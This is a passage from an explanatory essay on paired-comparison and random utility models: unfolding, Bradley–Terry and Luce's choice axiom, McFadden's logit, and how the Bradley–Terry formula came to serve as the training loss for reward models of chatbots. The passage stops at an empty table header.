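Folding the line at Ben's ideal point, 2, arranges the options in his order of preference. The researcher starts with many such orders and has to unfold them into one line that holds all the options and all the people, which is how the method got its name. The model fails if no such line exists. Three options can be ranked in six ways, but nobody on this line could rank two children, the middle option, last, which rules out two of the six. If many people did rank it last, the options would not lie on a single line in that order.

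The rankings can also show which of two distances is larger. Someone who prefers three children to two, but none to five, has an ideal point above the midpoint between two and three and below the midpoint between none and five. Two must therefore be closer to none than three is to five. On an evenly spaced scale, both midpoints would be 2.5, and nobody could have this pair of preferences.

Unfolding uses people's preferences to locate both the options and the people, so it needs no separate group of judges to place the options. Thurstone later wrote that researchers could scale attitude statements directly from records of who accepted and rejected them, although he knew of no developed procedure for this. Coombs's unfolding procedure does something similar with rankings.

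Real people are less consistent than Ana, Ben and Cleo, but a noise term can represent their wavering. If person i has the ideal point xᵢ and the options lie at a and b, then

P(i prefers A to B) = F(|xᵢ − b| − |xᵢ − a|).

This is a random utility model in which each person's utility for an option is minus the option's distance from that person's ideal point. People waver most when two options are about equally far from their ideal point.

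Sherif and his colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the month before the 1956 US presidential election. They gave 406 students nine statements, ranging from strongly pro-Republican to strongly pro-Democratic, and asked which they found acceptable and which objectionable. The charts for supporters of the two parties were almost mirror images, so averaging them would have produced a curve that described neither party. Most students with extreme positions rejected more statements than they accepted, which was much less common among moderates.

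However, a single line cannot represent every disagreement. LaFave and Sherif had assumed that integrationists were favourable to Black people and segregationists hostile, but they acknowledged exceptions. The Black Muslims of the time favoured Black people and supported segregation, while some hostile businessmen accepted integration because they wanted Black customers. Placing both groups correctly would take at least two dimensions, one for attitudes to Black people and one for attitudes to integration. Revelle notes that multidimensional scaling, which represents closeness as distance in a space of several dimensions, can now place people and options together.

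## How do the Bradley–Terry model and Luce's choice axiom arrive at one formula?

The Bradley–Terry model replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one that is almost the same shape. Its formula has three separate origins. Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician, wanted to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, both statisticians, wanted to compare foods. Duncan Luce, a psychologist, wanted to know how a person's choices from different sets of options are related. All of them ended up giving each option a positive number, its strength s, such that

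P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A is three times as strong as B, it wins three comparisons in four. The odds of A over B are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins. They equal the ratio of their strengths, s(A)/s(B), which is 3 here. The latent utility v(A) is the logarithm of s(A). Taking logarithms turns the ratio of strengths into a difference, so the log-odds equal v(A) − v(B).

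### Chess results

Zermelo published the formula first, in a 1928 paper that some later authors date to 1929. He was interested in tournaments where some pairs of players meet more often than others, so a simple count of wins can be unfair. Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo treated each player's strength as an unknown number and estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood, then a new method. Zermelo gave no argument for the formula. He applied it to the 1924 New York tournament, and the winner, Emanuel Lasker, wrote to him in appreciation.

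The score here is a player's strength, and games between the same two players can turn out differently. Nobody is judging who is stronger, so a win by the weaker player is a real result rather than a mistaken judgment.

When every player meets every other equally often, Zermelo's strengths rank the players in the same order as their total wins, so the method changes the order only in uneven tournaments. The researchers who revived paired comparisons in the 1950s did not cite his paper and may not have known of it. Arpad Elo, whose chess ratings use the same model, did not cite it either.

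### Pork roasts

Bradley and Terry published their version in 1952, as part of research on taste testing in Virginia. Food researchers usually asked tasters for scores, but some tasters used the whole scale and others only part of it. A taster who only has to say which of two samples is better needs no scale. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, lists the model's assumptions: the foods have "true ratings", the comparisons are independent, and the ratings give the probabilities through the formula. The rating is therefore a property of the food, and the tasters' responses vary.

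Bradley and Terry's own example shows two judges with different tastes, although the phrase "true ratings" suggests one right answer. The judges compared roasts from pigs raised on three diets, and each judge tasted every pair five times. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reprints the data.

| Diet | Wins with judge 1 (of 10) | Wins with judge 2 (of 10) | Wins in total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
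| First | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Third | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The totals give almost no sign that diet matters. A test for differences between the diets, assuming the judges agree, yields a chi-square of 1.07, and chance would produce a larger value more than half the time. A second test, of whether each judge needs a separate set of ratings, yields 8.50. Chance would produce a value at least that large about 1.4% of the time, although that figure is approximate with so few tastings. Judge 1 disliked the roast that judge 2 liked best, so adding their answers together hid both preferences.

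Bradley and Terry could detect this because the judges repeated each comparison and each judge's results were recorded separately. Thurstone's students had mostly judged each pair once. Bradley made a similar distinction in his 1953 paper when he discussed how to select small panels for detecting differences between foods. In some cases, he wrote, the members need not agree in their preferences, but each must be able to repeat a judgement. This criterion limits within-person variation but allows persistent disagreement between members.

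### One person and several menus

Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) begins with a condition on choices, without any hidden values or noise. Suppose that someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk takes coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%. If milk runs out, how often should the person choose coffee? Luce's choice axiom says that the remaining options keep their proportions, so the answer is 50/80, or 62.5%. In general, if S is a smaller set taken from a full set T, then

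P(A from S) = P(A from T) / (the sum of P(k from T) over all options k in S).

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain Luce's reasoning in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. A person might choose in two stages, first narrowing the options to a subset and then picking from it. If they narrow the options to coffee and tea with probability 0.8, then pick coffee from those two with probability 0.625, the probability of ending up with coffee is 0.5, the same as when choosing from all the options at once. Luce argued that for a simple decision the final probability should not depend on which subset the person passes through, but he accepted that it might for complicated choices.

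The ratio formula follows in one step. Let s(k) be the probability of choosing k from the full set T. Substituting this into the axiom gives

P(A from S) = s(A) / (the sum of s(k) over all options k in S),

and if S contains only A and B, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Multiplying every strength by the same constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Luce's strengths describe how strongly one person tends towards each option, and what varies is that person's choice from one occasion to the next.

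The axiom needs data on choices from larger sets, which paired comparisons do not provide. For pairs alone, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points to a different condition, the product rule. It requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The product rule also leads to the formula. We can pick any option as a reference and define every other option's strength, s, as its odds against that one. The odds of A over B are then s(A)/s(B).

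The psychologist Gordon Bower derived the same formula from a model of a rat choosing at a fork in a maze. In *Response Strengths and Choice Probability* (Bower, 1960), the rat looks at one alley and either walks in or looks away and starts again. If it is equally likely to look left or right, it enters the black alley with probability b/(b + w), where b is the chance that it walks in when looking at the black alley and w is the same chance for the white one. The model also predicted quite accurately how often rats would look back and forth before choosing. In this model, choices vary with where the rat happens to be looking, and the rat need not misperceive either alley.

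### Noise that produces the formula

To derive the formula from a random utility model, one needs noise that follows the Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential:

P(e ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)).

The Gumbel distribution has a longer tail towards high values. The proof in Yellott (1977), *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment...*, goes back to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley and in effect treats the choice as a race between the options.

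Let Y(A) be a random waiting time with an exponential distribution, the kind in which the chance of finishing in the next instant never changes. Then −log Y(A) has the Gumbel distribution. Using it as the noise term gives

U(A) = v(A) + e(A) = log s(A) − log Y(A) = −log(Y(A)/s(A)).

The option with the highest U is therefore the one with the smallest Y/s. Dividing a waiting time by s makes the option finish s times as fast, so each option is a runner who finishes at rate s. The probability that A finishes first is

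∫ s(A) exp(−s(A)t) exp(−s(B)t) dt = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where the integral runs over all times t from zero and the last factor in it is the chance that B is still running. With more runners, the sum of all their rates replaces s(A) + s(B), which gives Luce's formula for any set.

Hamilton and colleagues report that in 1967 W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh proposed a psychological motivation for this noise. Suppose a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, it has a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest stimulus, it usually has a Gumbel distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

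The logistic formula and Thurstone's normal model are hard to distinguish using paired comparisons. In Thurstone's example, 90% of judges say that offence A is worse than B, and 55% say that B is worse than C. The log-odds, 2.20 and 0.20, add up to 2.40, so the logistic formula predicts that 91.7% will say A is worse than C. Thurstone's model predicts 92.0%. Even if the first two percentages were known exactly, detecting the difference reliably would take around 20,000 judgements of A against C. Bower agreed that paired comparisons could not decide between the two in practice. He found a reason to favour the ratio formula in his model of the rat at the fork, which leads to that formula and had also predicted how often the rats looked back and forth.

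Other kinds of noise besides Gumbel also produce logistic differences. Noise affects a choice between two options only through the difference between their noise terms, and different noise distributions can give that difference the same distribution. Hamilton and colleagues give an example in which each option produces an exponential random amount with mean s, and the larger amount wins. For pairs this gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, although the noise on the logarithmic scale is a mirror image of the Gumbel.

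Choices among three options distinguish Gumbel noise from its mirror image. Suppose A has strength 2, and B and C each have strength 1. In pairwise choices, A beats each rival two-thirds of the time with either kind of noise. When all three are available, A wins 50% of the time with Gumbel noise and 53% with the mirror-image noise. Yellott proved that if the disturbances are independent and share one distribution, several distributions reproduce Luce's probabilities for pairs, but only the Gumbel also does so for triples.

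The theorem requires that independence. Yellott points out that adding the same random amount to every option's utility never changes which option has the highest, so without independence even choices from large sets could not identify the distribution.

He also found a simpler condition that singles out the Gumbel. If someone is choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same when there are ten identical servings of each. In a random utility model, each serving gets its own noise, and only the serving of each drink with the highest utility can be chosen. With Gumbel noise, having ten servings raises that highest utility by the same average amount for every drink and leaves its spread unchanged, so the chances stay the same. With normal noise, the highest utility among many servings varies less than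 the utility of a single serving, so differences in average utility between the drinks matter more and the favourite is chosen more often.

### Observed wins and expected wins

Fitting the model by maximum likelihood leads to a simple condition. Let w(A,B) be the number of times A beat B, n(A,B) the number of times anyone compared them, and p(A,B) the fitted probability that A wins. The logarithm of the likelihood is the sum, over all pairs, of

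w(A,B) log p(A,B) + w(B,A) log p(B,A).

Now raise v(A) slightly. Under the logistic formula, log p(A,B) rises at the rate 1 − p(A,B), while log p(B,A) falls at the rate p(A,B). At the maximum these effects cancel when summed over all of A's opponents B:

Σ [w(A,B)(1 − p(A,B)) − w(B,A) p(A,B)] = 0.

Since w(A,B) + w(B,A) = n(A,B), this simplifies to

Σ w(A,B) = Σ n(A,B) p(A,B).

The left side is the number of comparisons A won, and the right side is the number it should have won according to the fitted scores. The two must be equal for every option. For judge 1, the fitted strengths of the three pork diets are in the ratio 1 : 9 : 9. The first diet therefore has a 10% chance of beating each of the others, and over five tastings of each pair it should win 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 time, as it did.

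In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this equality from Zermelo through Bradley and Terry to later authors, all of whom assumed that the model had generated the data. But the derivation does not require the judges to follow the formula. The equality also holds when judges have different preferences, so matching totals are not evidence that the model is right.

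Testing the model requires looking at individual pairs. Bradley does this for a taste test with 372 comparisons of four versions of a product. The most popular version won 205 comparisons, and the fitted model reproduces that total. Against one rival, that version won 112 of 140 comparisons, while the model predicts 116. The misfit over all pairs was small enough to be due to chance. Bradley wrote that the model usually fits food data well. When it did not, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

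Given how often each pair was compared, the fitted scores depend only on each option's total wins. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A gives each option one win, and so does someone with all three preferences reversed. In both cases, the fitted scores for the three options are equal.

Finite scores do not always exist. If one option wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without limit. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives the usual condition for a unique solution, that the comparisons are strongly connected. This means that however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten one in the other. Zermelo's procedure then finds the solution from any positive starting values. It repeatedly replaces each strength with

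s(A) = (A's wins) / Σ [n(A,B) / (s(A) + s(B))],

using the previous strengths on the right. This is the same condition rearranged, and in Bradley's experience about ten rounds give four correct decimals.

### What the formula rules out

Once two of the percentages are known, the product rule fixes the third. In one of several tests that Bower reports, rats chose sugar over wheat 55% of the time and wheat over casein, a milk protein, 70% of the time. The rule predicts 74% for sugar over casein, and the observed figure was 73.8%. In two surveys about car colours, the predictions for students were 87% and 70%, and the observed shares were 89% and 71%. These are good results for so strict a rule, but the percentages pool many rats or students, so they don't show that any individual obeyed it. Pooling can also make the rule fail, because people with different orders of preference can produce a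 majority cycle.

Weaker conditions limit the third percentage without determining it. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they prefer A to C at least half the time. The moderate version requires more than 60%, the smaller of the two figures, and the strong version requires more than 80%, the larger. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts 85.7%. Every model in which the probability depends only on v(A) − v(B) implies the strong version, because the gap between A and C is the sum of two positive gaps and so is larger than either. A failure of strong transitivity therefore counts against Thurstone's Case V as well as Bradley–Terry.

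Such failures are common when some options are easier to compare than others. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, collects three examples. In the first, prison inmates judged which of two rectangles was larger. In the second, students chose between lotteries, two of which the researchers had adjusted until each student found them about equally good. In the third, female frogs chose between males' calls.

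| Choice | A over B | B over C | Formula's prediction for A over C | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 85% | 50% | 85% | 67% |
| Lotteries | 95% | 50% | 95% | 78% |
| Frog calls | 63% | 84% | 90% | 69% |

All three cases violate strong transitivity but satisfy the moderate version. He and Natenzon cite a 1992 review, which found more generally that strong transitivity often fails, while the weak and moderate versions usually hold.

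An example they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage suggests why. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still cannot decide between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony. Similarly, the inmates found it easier to compare rectangles of similar shape.

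He and Natenzon describe a model that allows for this by dividing the gap in utility by a distance d that measures how different the two options are:

P(A over B) = F((v(A) − v(B)) / d(A,B)).

Thurstone's law with correlations that can vary from pair to pair is a special case, where d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two perceptions. The rectangles had a correct answer, so a difference in values cannot explain the failure there. A vote close to 50–50 may just mean that the options are hard to compare, even if one is clearly better.

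Under Luce's axiom, adding or removing other options also doesn't change the odds between two that remain, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bower tested this by asking 170 students for their first choice from every set of two, three or four car colour schemes. On average, the ratio between the shares of two schemes was 2.15 in pairs, 2.21 in triples and 2.19 in the full set. The average was close to constant, but it combined six ratios, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

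The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using two recordings of the same symphony as his example. The best-known version uses buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which nobody cares about. Any two of the three options would split the commuters evenly, so all three have the same strength, and the formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each.

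| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, according to the formula | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, if only bus passengers switch | 50% | 25% | 25% |

A new coat of paint is unlikely to persuade a third of the drivers to take the bus. The prediction comes from assuming that the two buses have independent disturbances, although anything that makes a commuter like one bus would also apply to the other. Economists who use the formula to forecast travel therefore often group similar options.

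The axiom can fail for the town as a whole even when each commuter's choices satisfy it. This happens if half the commuters always drive and the other half always take a bus, picking its colour at random. A survey of only pairwise choices would not reveal the failure, because every pair splits 50–50 and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly.

When pairwise comparisons reflect settled preferences, adding an option can reverse the order of the fitted scores. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to answer B, and 40 prefer B. Now add B′, a copy of B with a small flaw that everyone notices. The 60 rank the answers A, B, B′, and the 40 rank them B, B′, A. If everyone judges every pair, A wins 120 comparisons, B wins 140 and B′ wins 40. Because the fitted scores must reproduce these totals, B now scores higher than A, and the model implies that about 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% still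 prefer A. Halpern and colleagues warn that reward models may be sensitive to near-copies in this way, since language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

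## Does the random term describe a wavering person or a varied population?

Luce wrote his choice axiom about one person choosing on different occasions. Economists who took up random utility around 1960 also began with one person. By the mid-1970s they were using the same equations to describe many people who each choose once.

### From one person to a population

Economic theory assumed that a consumer has one fixed order of preference and always follows it. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) describes several attempts to relax this assumption. In 1936 Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen proposed that a consumer comparing similar goods may hesitate, and so choose differently when facing the same choice again. More time to try the goods would reduce the hesitation. In 1956 Richard Quandt suggested that people consider different features of a product at different times and may also have a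 taste for variety.

Jacob Marschak, who gave random utility models their name in 1960, wrote that his concepts applied to "a single given person" unless he said otherwise. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, represented such a person by a probability for each possible ranking of the options. Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, illustrates this with someone who chooses among three options on five occasions. If the options are coffee, tea and milk, the person ranks them in that order on three occasions and as milk, coffee, tea on the other two. The person therefore chooses coffee 60% of the time, milk 40% and tea never.

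Daniel McFadden, an economist who studied how people travel to work, applied the probabilities to a population instead. He recalled in Access Magazine that he began in the mid-1960s with the observation that self-interested people with different tastes make different choices. Suppose driving costs $3 more than the bus and saves 20 minutes. Commuters who value their time at more than $9 an hour will drive, and the rest will take the bus. If 75% of commuters are above that tipping point, the model gives a 75% probability of driving, even though no commuter hesitates. If parking charges rise by $1, the tipping point moves to $12 an hour and some drivers switch to the bus.

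In McFadden's conditional logit model of 1974, the random term describes a varied population. The fixed part of utility, v, depends on what the analyst has recorded, such as cost, travel time and income. The random part, e, has a Gumbel distribution, which leads to Luce's ratio formula. Batley reports that McFadden described v as the "representative" tastes of the population and e as the individual's departure from them. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts this with the psychologists' view that individual choice is inherently probabilistic. In McFadden's model, each person's choice is deterministic, and the randomness comes from drawing a person from the population without knowing everything about them.

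Batley thinks the change was pragmatic, because economists cared more about markets than individuals and rarely had data on repeated choices. McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) adds a theoretical reason. People with fixed utilities who always choose the best option behave as classical economics expects, and a model of such people is "formally equivalent" to a model of one person who draws a new utility function for every choice. In Batley's example, five people could replace the five occasions. If three of them always rank coffee first and two always rank milk first, the percentages are the same as before.

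### Why the percentages are the same

Suppose 75% of answers favour A over B. On the logistic curve this is a gap of 1.10 in latent utility, so a person picks A whenever e(B) − e(A) is less than 1.10. Nothing in this rule specifies how long a disturbance lasts. If each person draws a new one for every choice, everyone has a 75% chance of picking A each time. Someone who answers twice then contradicts their earlier answer with probability

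0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375.

If each person draws a disturbance once and keeps it, 75% of people draw a difference below 1.10 and always pick A, while the other 25% always pick B. Nobody contradicts an earlier answer. The expected results for 400 people are as follows.

| | A both times | A, then B | B, then A | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disturbance for every choice | 225 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
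| One disturbance per person | 300 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Each round produces 300 votes for A and 100 for B in both populations. The same reasoning applies to every pair of options and every noise distribution, so no collection of pooled pairwise percentages can distinguish the two populations. Economists call this a failure of identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines identification as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations.

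An analyst who knows who gave each answer can distinguish wavering people from a varied population without repeating a question. If A, B and C have strengths 9, 3 and 1, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 90%. People with fixed disturbances each have a fixed ranking, so none of them gives circular answers. If people draw new disturbances for each pair, the chance of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or about 5.6%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so about 11% of people would give circular answers.

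Some pooled percentages would rule out both interpretations. Any ranking of three options can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". So the percentages of the time that each statement holds cannot add up to more than 200, whether the rankings come from different people or from one person in different moods. If each statement held 70% of the time, the total would be 210, and no random utility model could explain it. McFadden describes a general version of this test, but passing it does not show whether people waver or differ.

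### What the analyst leaves out

McFadden's description of the random term changed over the years, and by 2000 he was calling it "unobserved factors", as Batley notes. In 1977 the economist Charles Manski had listed four sources of such factors. The analyst may have left out some features of the options, such as how crowded a bus is. People's tastes may differ in ways the analyst has not recorded, as when some commuters mind crowds more than others. The recorded data may contain errors or be incomplete. The analyst may also have used a substitute for the quantity that matters, such as the average journey time for a district instead of a commuter's own.

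If the random term represents factors the analyst does not observe, a commuter may know exactly what they want and choose it every time. But this interpretation does not settle how people will choose tomorrow. The unobserved factor could be a dislike of crowds, which may last for years, or rain, which may stop overnight.

The size of the noise therefore depends partly on the dataset. If the analyst adds the weather to the model, its effect moves from e to v and the remaining noise shrinks. Batley reports that survey answers about hypothetical choices usually contain less noise than records of real ones. Since the noise sets the unit of utility, economists have to rescale one set of estimates before combining the two.

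*Dissecting the random component of utility* describes differences between people as only one component of what the analyst cannot observe. The review finds that the variance of the random term is unlikely to be constant between people, or even for one person at different times and places.

### Separating tastes from noise

McFadden did not insist that each person has a fixed utility. He thought it might be more realistic to assume some randomness within each person, and he suggested that a population might be a mixture of people who differ from one another and also waver. One way to represent such a mixture is to give each person i a set of taste weights, aᵢ, for the recorded features of an option, z(A), and to add a separate noise term:

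Uᵢ(A) = aᵢ · z(A) + eᵢ(A).

Commuters, for example, might place one weight on cost and another on time. Two buses that differ only in colour have almost the same features, so someone who prefers one bus to driving will also prefer the other. The model therefore avoids predicting that a new colour of bus will attract a third of the drivers. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Hausman and Wise, 1978) developed a version with varying preferences for the same reason.

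The version with Gumbel noise is called mixed logit. For someone with weights a, the choice probabilities follow the logistic formula. The probability for the whole population is their average over the distribution of tastes, G:

P(A over B) = ∫ F(a · (z(A) − z(B))) dG(a).

McFadden and Train (2000) interpret the random weights in mixed logit as differences in taste among people whose individual choices follow the ordinary logit model. As the Academy notes, they also showed that mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. This flexibility makes the model useful for forecasting, but it makes a good fit weak evidence about why choices vary.

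Pooled percentages can reveal something about tastes if the options differ by varying amounts. Suppose drinks differ only in sweetness and the taste for sweetness is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1, so that about 16% of people dislike it. Suppose also that the difference between the two noise terms is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If one drink is sweeter by d, McFadden's formula for normal tastes and noise gives

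P(sweeter drink) = F(d / √(d² + 1)),

where F is now the cumulative normal curve. The sweeter drink wins 76% of choices when d is 1 and 83% when d is 4. If everyone had the same taste and only the noise varied, a model that gave 76% at the smaller difference would give 99.8% at the larger one. A minority that holds at 17% when the difference is large therefore suggests that some people dislike sweetness.

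But it could also mean that everyone's appetite for sugar changes from day to day. If each person drew a new taste weight from the same distribution for every choice, none of the percentages would change. Mixed logit fitted to one choice per person can separate variation linked to recorded features from other variation, but it cannot show whether a person's taste lasts. Showing that requires several choices from each person and a record of who made them.

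Return to the 75% vote for A, and suppose that 13 people in every 16 favour A, while the other three favour B. Each person picks their favourite 90% of the time. The overall share for A is 75%, and the chance that someone picks A twice is

(13/16) × 0.9² + (3/16) × 0.1² = 0.66.

If people instead drew a new favourite before each choice, in the same proportions, the chance would be 0.75², or 56%. They would then contradict themselves 37.5% of the time, compared with 18% in the population with lasting favourites and zero if everyone always chose a lasting favourite. Batley points out that surveys of hypothetical choices usually give each person several tasks, so they can provide evidence about variation both within and between people.

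Even with repeated choices, it is hard to separate the strength of a person's preferences from how consistently they choose, because doubling their taste weights has the same effect on their choices as halving their noise. An analyst who assumes everyone has equal noise may therefore fail to distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show how much more an analyst can learn from data that link each person's answers. They reconsider experiments in which people choose between a safe and a risky gamble and state values that imply a preference between the two. More people usually favour the safe gamble when they choose than when they state values, and many researchers took this to mean that people have no stable preferences.

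But stable preferences can produce different percentages if one task is noisier than the other. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safe gamble. If everyone chooses without error, 60% choose it. If their stated values match their preferences only 70% of the time, 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, value it more highly.

O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which pairs of percentages stable preferences allow. Under their strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments fell outside that range by more than chance would explain. The figure was 12% in a second collection of 424 experiments, which recorded both kinds of answer from the same people. When the researchers linked each person's answers and assumed normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The assumption of normal distributions, rather than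 unstable preferences, could explain the rejections, but pooled percentages had hidden most of the conflict between the data and the model.

### Which purposes require an answer

A transport planner who only needs to know how many people will ride a train can often ignore the distinction. In the early 1970s McFadden's team surveyed commuters before the opening of BART, a new rail system in the San Francisco area. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admits that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since his team had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much they would use buses. Even a correct total does not show whether the same people ride each day. Out of 1,000 commuters, the same 63 might ride every day. Or all 1,000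 might decide afresh each morning with a 6.3% chance of taking the train, in which case about 730 would ride at least once in 20 working days. Both cases average 63 riders a day, but a company selling monthly passes would need to know which one applies.

The distinction also affects how precise a forecast is. Suppose 100 people answer the same question ten times each, and 75% of the 1,000 answers favour A. If every answer is an independent draw, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. If each person always repeats the same answer, there are only 100 independent observations, and the standard error is 4.3 points.

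An adviser to one person needs to know whether that person's past choices predict the next one better than the population's percentages do. If everyone's random term is drawn afresh for each choice, someone who chose B yesterday still has a 75% chance of choosing A today, so A is the best guess for everyone. If people never waver, the best guess is whatever they chose before, and recommending A to everyone fails the same quarter of the population every time. In the population where each person has a lasting favourite and picks it 90% of the time, those who chose A choose it again 88% of the time, while those who chose B switch to A only 36% of the time. An analyst who ignored differences in taste might conclude that choosing A makes people like it more, a problem McFadden calls "spurious contagion". A chatbot also serves one person at a time, but developers usually fit its reward model to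 choices pooled across people, as if they were forecasting a market.

Economists often estimate the welfare lost when an option disappears by calculating the fall in the average of each person's highest available utility. With Gumbel noise, that average is the logarithm of the sum of the options' strengths, plus a constant. In the 75% example, A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, so removing B lowers the average by log 4 − log 3, or 0.29. How to interpret this figure depends on why people choose B.

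| Why 25% of choices are for B | Effect of removing B |
|---|---|
| A quarter of people always prefer it | They lose 1.15 each on average, and the others lose nothing |
| Everyone prefers it a quarter of the time | Everyone loses 1.15 on average on those occasions |
| Everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake a quarter of the time | Everyone gains 1.10 on those occasions, an average gain of 0.27 |

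Removing B causes an average loss of 0.29 whether a quarter of people always prefer B or everyone sometimes does, although the loss falls on different people. Batley notes that economists take this average over occasions, people or both. But if people choose B by mistake, the same data imply that removing it would help. Batley also objects that the calculation relies on the sizes of utility differences, whereas Block and Marschak's theory gives meaning only to the order of the options.

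McFadden and two colleagues used a choice model to estimate the value of the recreation Alaskans lost after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. In *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models*, Bhattacharya (2021) predicts such losses without assuming a particular noise distribution, but he still assumes a varied population in which each person maximises utility. That assumption rules out the kind of mistake in the table's last row.

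McFadden later accepted that people's choices depend on their perceptions, which can be mistaken. Drivers, for example, pay more attention to parking charges than to depreciation. A driver who overlooks depreciation every morning may drive too often without wavering, so even perfectly consistent choices can be a poor guide to what would benefit the chooser.

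## How did the model become the training objective of reward models?

In 2017 researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train software on tasks for which nobody could write a scoring rule, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. They asked people to compare pairs of the software's attempts, and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn those judgements into a score that the software could be trained to increase. Within five years OpenAI and Anthropic were using the same formula to train chatbots.

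### Judging clips of a robot

In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a number that normally comes from a fixed rule such as the score of a video game. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the rule with a neural network fitted to human judgements. Contractors read a description of the task in one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and said which clip they preferred. The network gave each moment of a clip a reward r, and the researchers assumed that

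P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(Σr₁) / (exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with exp(Σr) as a clip's strength. Training a robot to do backflips took 900 judgements, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

Contractors could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Under the plain formula, the chance of choosing the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows. But people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This changed the probability to 0.9 × (the formula's value) + 0.05, which never rises above 95%.

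In most of these experiments, errors were clearly defined because the robots and games had built-in scores, which the researchers hid from the software. They could therefore compare the contractors with a simulated judge that always picked the higher-scoring clip. On most of the games, human answers worked about as well as the simulated judge's or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the shortfall might come from people's errors or from inconsistency between contractors who judged the same run. Their formula treats both as noise. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, interprets the formula as a model of a "stochastic teacher" and suggests that later methods might learn more efficiently by approximating the teacher's irrationality.

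### The loss and one step of training

With language models, annotators judge whole answers, so each answer gets one score and there is nothing to sum. Developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For one comparison the loss is

L(θ) = −log σ(r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r)).

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the answer the annotator chose and y_r is the answer they rejected; no symbol identifies the annotator. The reward model r_θ, with adjustable weights θ, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which plays the role of the latent utility v. The logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the gap between the two scores into the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Because of the minus sign, minimising the average loss over the dataset is the same as maximising the likelihood. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are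 equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Suppose answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0, so the model predicts that 73% of annotators will choose A. The first annotator chooses A. Raising A's score or lowering B's would now reduce the loss at a rate of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. A gradient step moves each score by this rate times a small number called the learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.1, A's score rises by 0.027 and B's falls by the same amount. A second annotator then compares the same pair and chooses B. The predicted probability of this choice was only 26%, so the rate is now 0.74 and the scores move almost three times as far in the opposite direction.

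| | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
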